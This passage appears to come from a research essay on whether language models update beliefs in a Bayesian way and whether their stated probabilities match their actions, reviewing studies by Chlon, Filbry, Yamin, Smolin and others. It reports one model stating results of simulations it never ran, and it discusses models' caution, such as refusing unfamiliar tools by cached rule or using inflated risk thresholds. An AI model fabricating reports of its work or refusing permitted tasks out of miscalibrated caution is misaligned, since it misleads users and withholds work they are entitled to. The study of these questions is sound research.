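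Chlon and colleagues averaged the Qwen2.5 7B model's forecasts over different orders. After one example, the averaged forecasts were 3.3 bits closer to the half-observation forecast than to the observed frequencies. This difference fell to 0.76 bits after four examples and 0.001 bits after 256, when the half-observation forecast nearly equals the observed frequencies. So the model hedges when it has few examples and hedges less as it sees more, roughly as a weak prior predicts. But the experiment couldn't determine which weak prior fits best. After four examples, the 7B model was 0.012 bits closer to the half-observation forecast than to the full-observation one, while the 14B model was 0.003 bits closer to the full-observation one.

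Chlon and colleagues also found causal evidence that the counts produce these forecasts. For coin tosses, they took the activations along a few learned directions in one prompt and inserted them into another prompt with different counts. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference in output, whereas random directions restored essentially none.

A prior fitted to coin tosses and symbols reveals little about the same model's prior over, say, whether an unfamiliar command will delete files. An experimenter would have to fit that prior separately, using examples of commands and their results.

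### References built from the model's own judgments

Another way to do without the training prior is to ask the model for the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using the game Twenty Questions. The model judged how probable each answer would be for each candidate animal. The researchers started with equal probabilities for all the animals, updated them by Bayes' rule using the model's judgments, and compared the result with the model's belief given all the answers together. When five open models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their beliefs soon diverged from those their own judgments implied. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

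Whether the judgments come from the same conversation affects how consistent they are. Filbry and colleagues elicited probabilities for related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with reviewers, and checked whether a bettor could use them to guarantee a profit. When each probability came from a separate conversation, the bettor could do so in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When the probabilities came from a single conversation, the bettor could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma.

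In a further task, Filbry and colleagues gave the models an explicit prior over invented classes of protein and the probabilities of every test result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, newer models came very close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run, but with access to Python it matched the Bayesian agent.

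These results show that a model can calculate a posterior when someone writes down the prior, but the same model might still refuse an unfamiliar tool because of a cached rule that is not part of that calculation.

Coherence also improves with scale in models trained only to predict text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares such models from five families and finds that the larger and more capable ones update more consistently. Qiu and others (2026), whom Filbry and colleagues cite, fine-tune models directly towards Bayesian updates. As with forced openings, success in this fine-tuning is little evidence of how the original model updated.

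### From forecast to action

Even a perfectly coherent forecast may not influence what a model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection on four medical tasks with two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

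If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's condition, the model's action should not improve a prediction of the condition based on that probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Knowing the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

A model that always deferred would pass, because a constant action carries no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether actions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no shift in some part of the range, and Llama's actions on fever cases moved inconsistently. Models with more coherent probabilities didn't necessarily act more consistently with those probabilities, so a martingale test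 can't replace a test of action.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a closer connection in newer models. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The prompts asked for probabilities, decisions and bets. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single belief z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, their model is

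log odds of acting = α + β × log[z/(1 − z)].

The model is equally likely to act or not when the log odds of z equal −α/β, which gives its decision threshold. In the most capable models, one inferred belief predicted the other responses well, and a single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power.

Weaker models often changed their thresholds with the wording. A bet at two-to-one odds is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds one third, but these models often required a higher probability for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. Suppose a model estimates the chance of winning at 0.4 and declines because its threshold for bets is 0.5. The caution comes from the threshold, not from a pessimistic estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly reports that models' decisions about contracts were roughly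 rational given their own stated chances of success, but that every model was risk-averse.

Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest a less severe interpretation of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow. A probability and an action from separate conversations may therefore reflect different beliefs. The action would then add information beyond the stated probability, even if the model were consistent within each conversation.

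Both studies presented all the evidence about each case at once, so neither measured how caution changes as evidence accumulates. An experimenter could measure this by running the earlier test of switching payoffs, recording the model's stated probability alongside its choices, then adding harmless outcomes to the same conversation and repeating both measurements. If a belief about danger causes the caution, z should change with the evidence while the decision threshold for each payoff stays the same.
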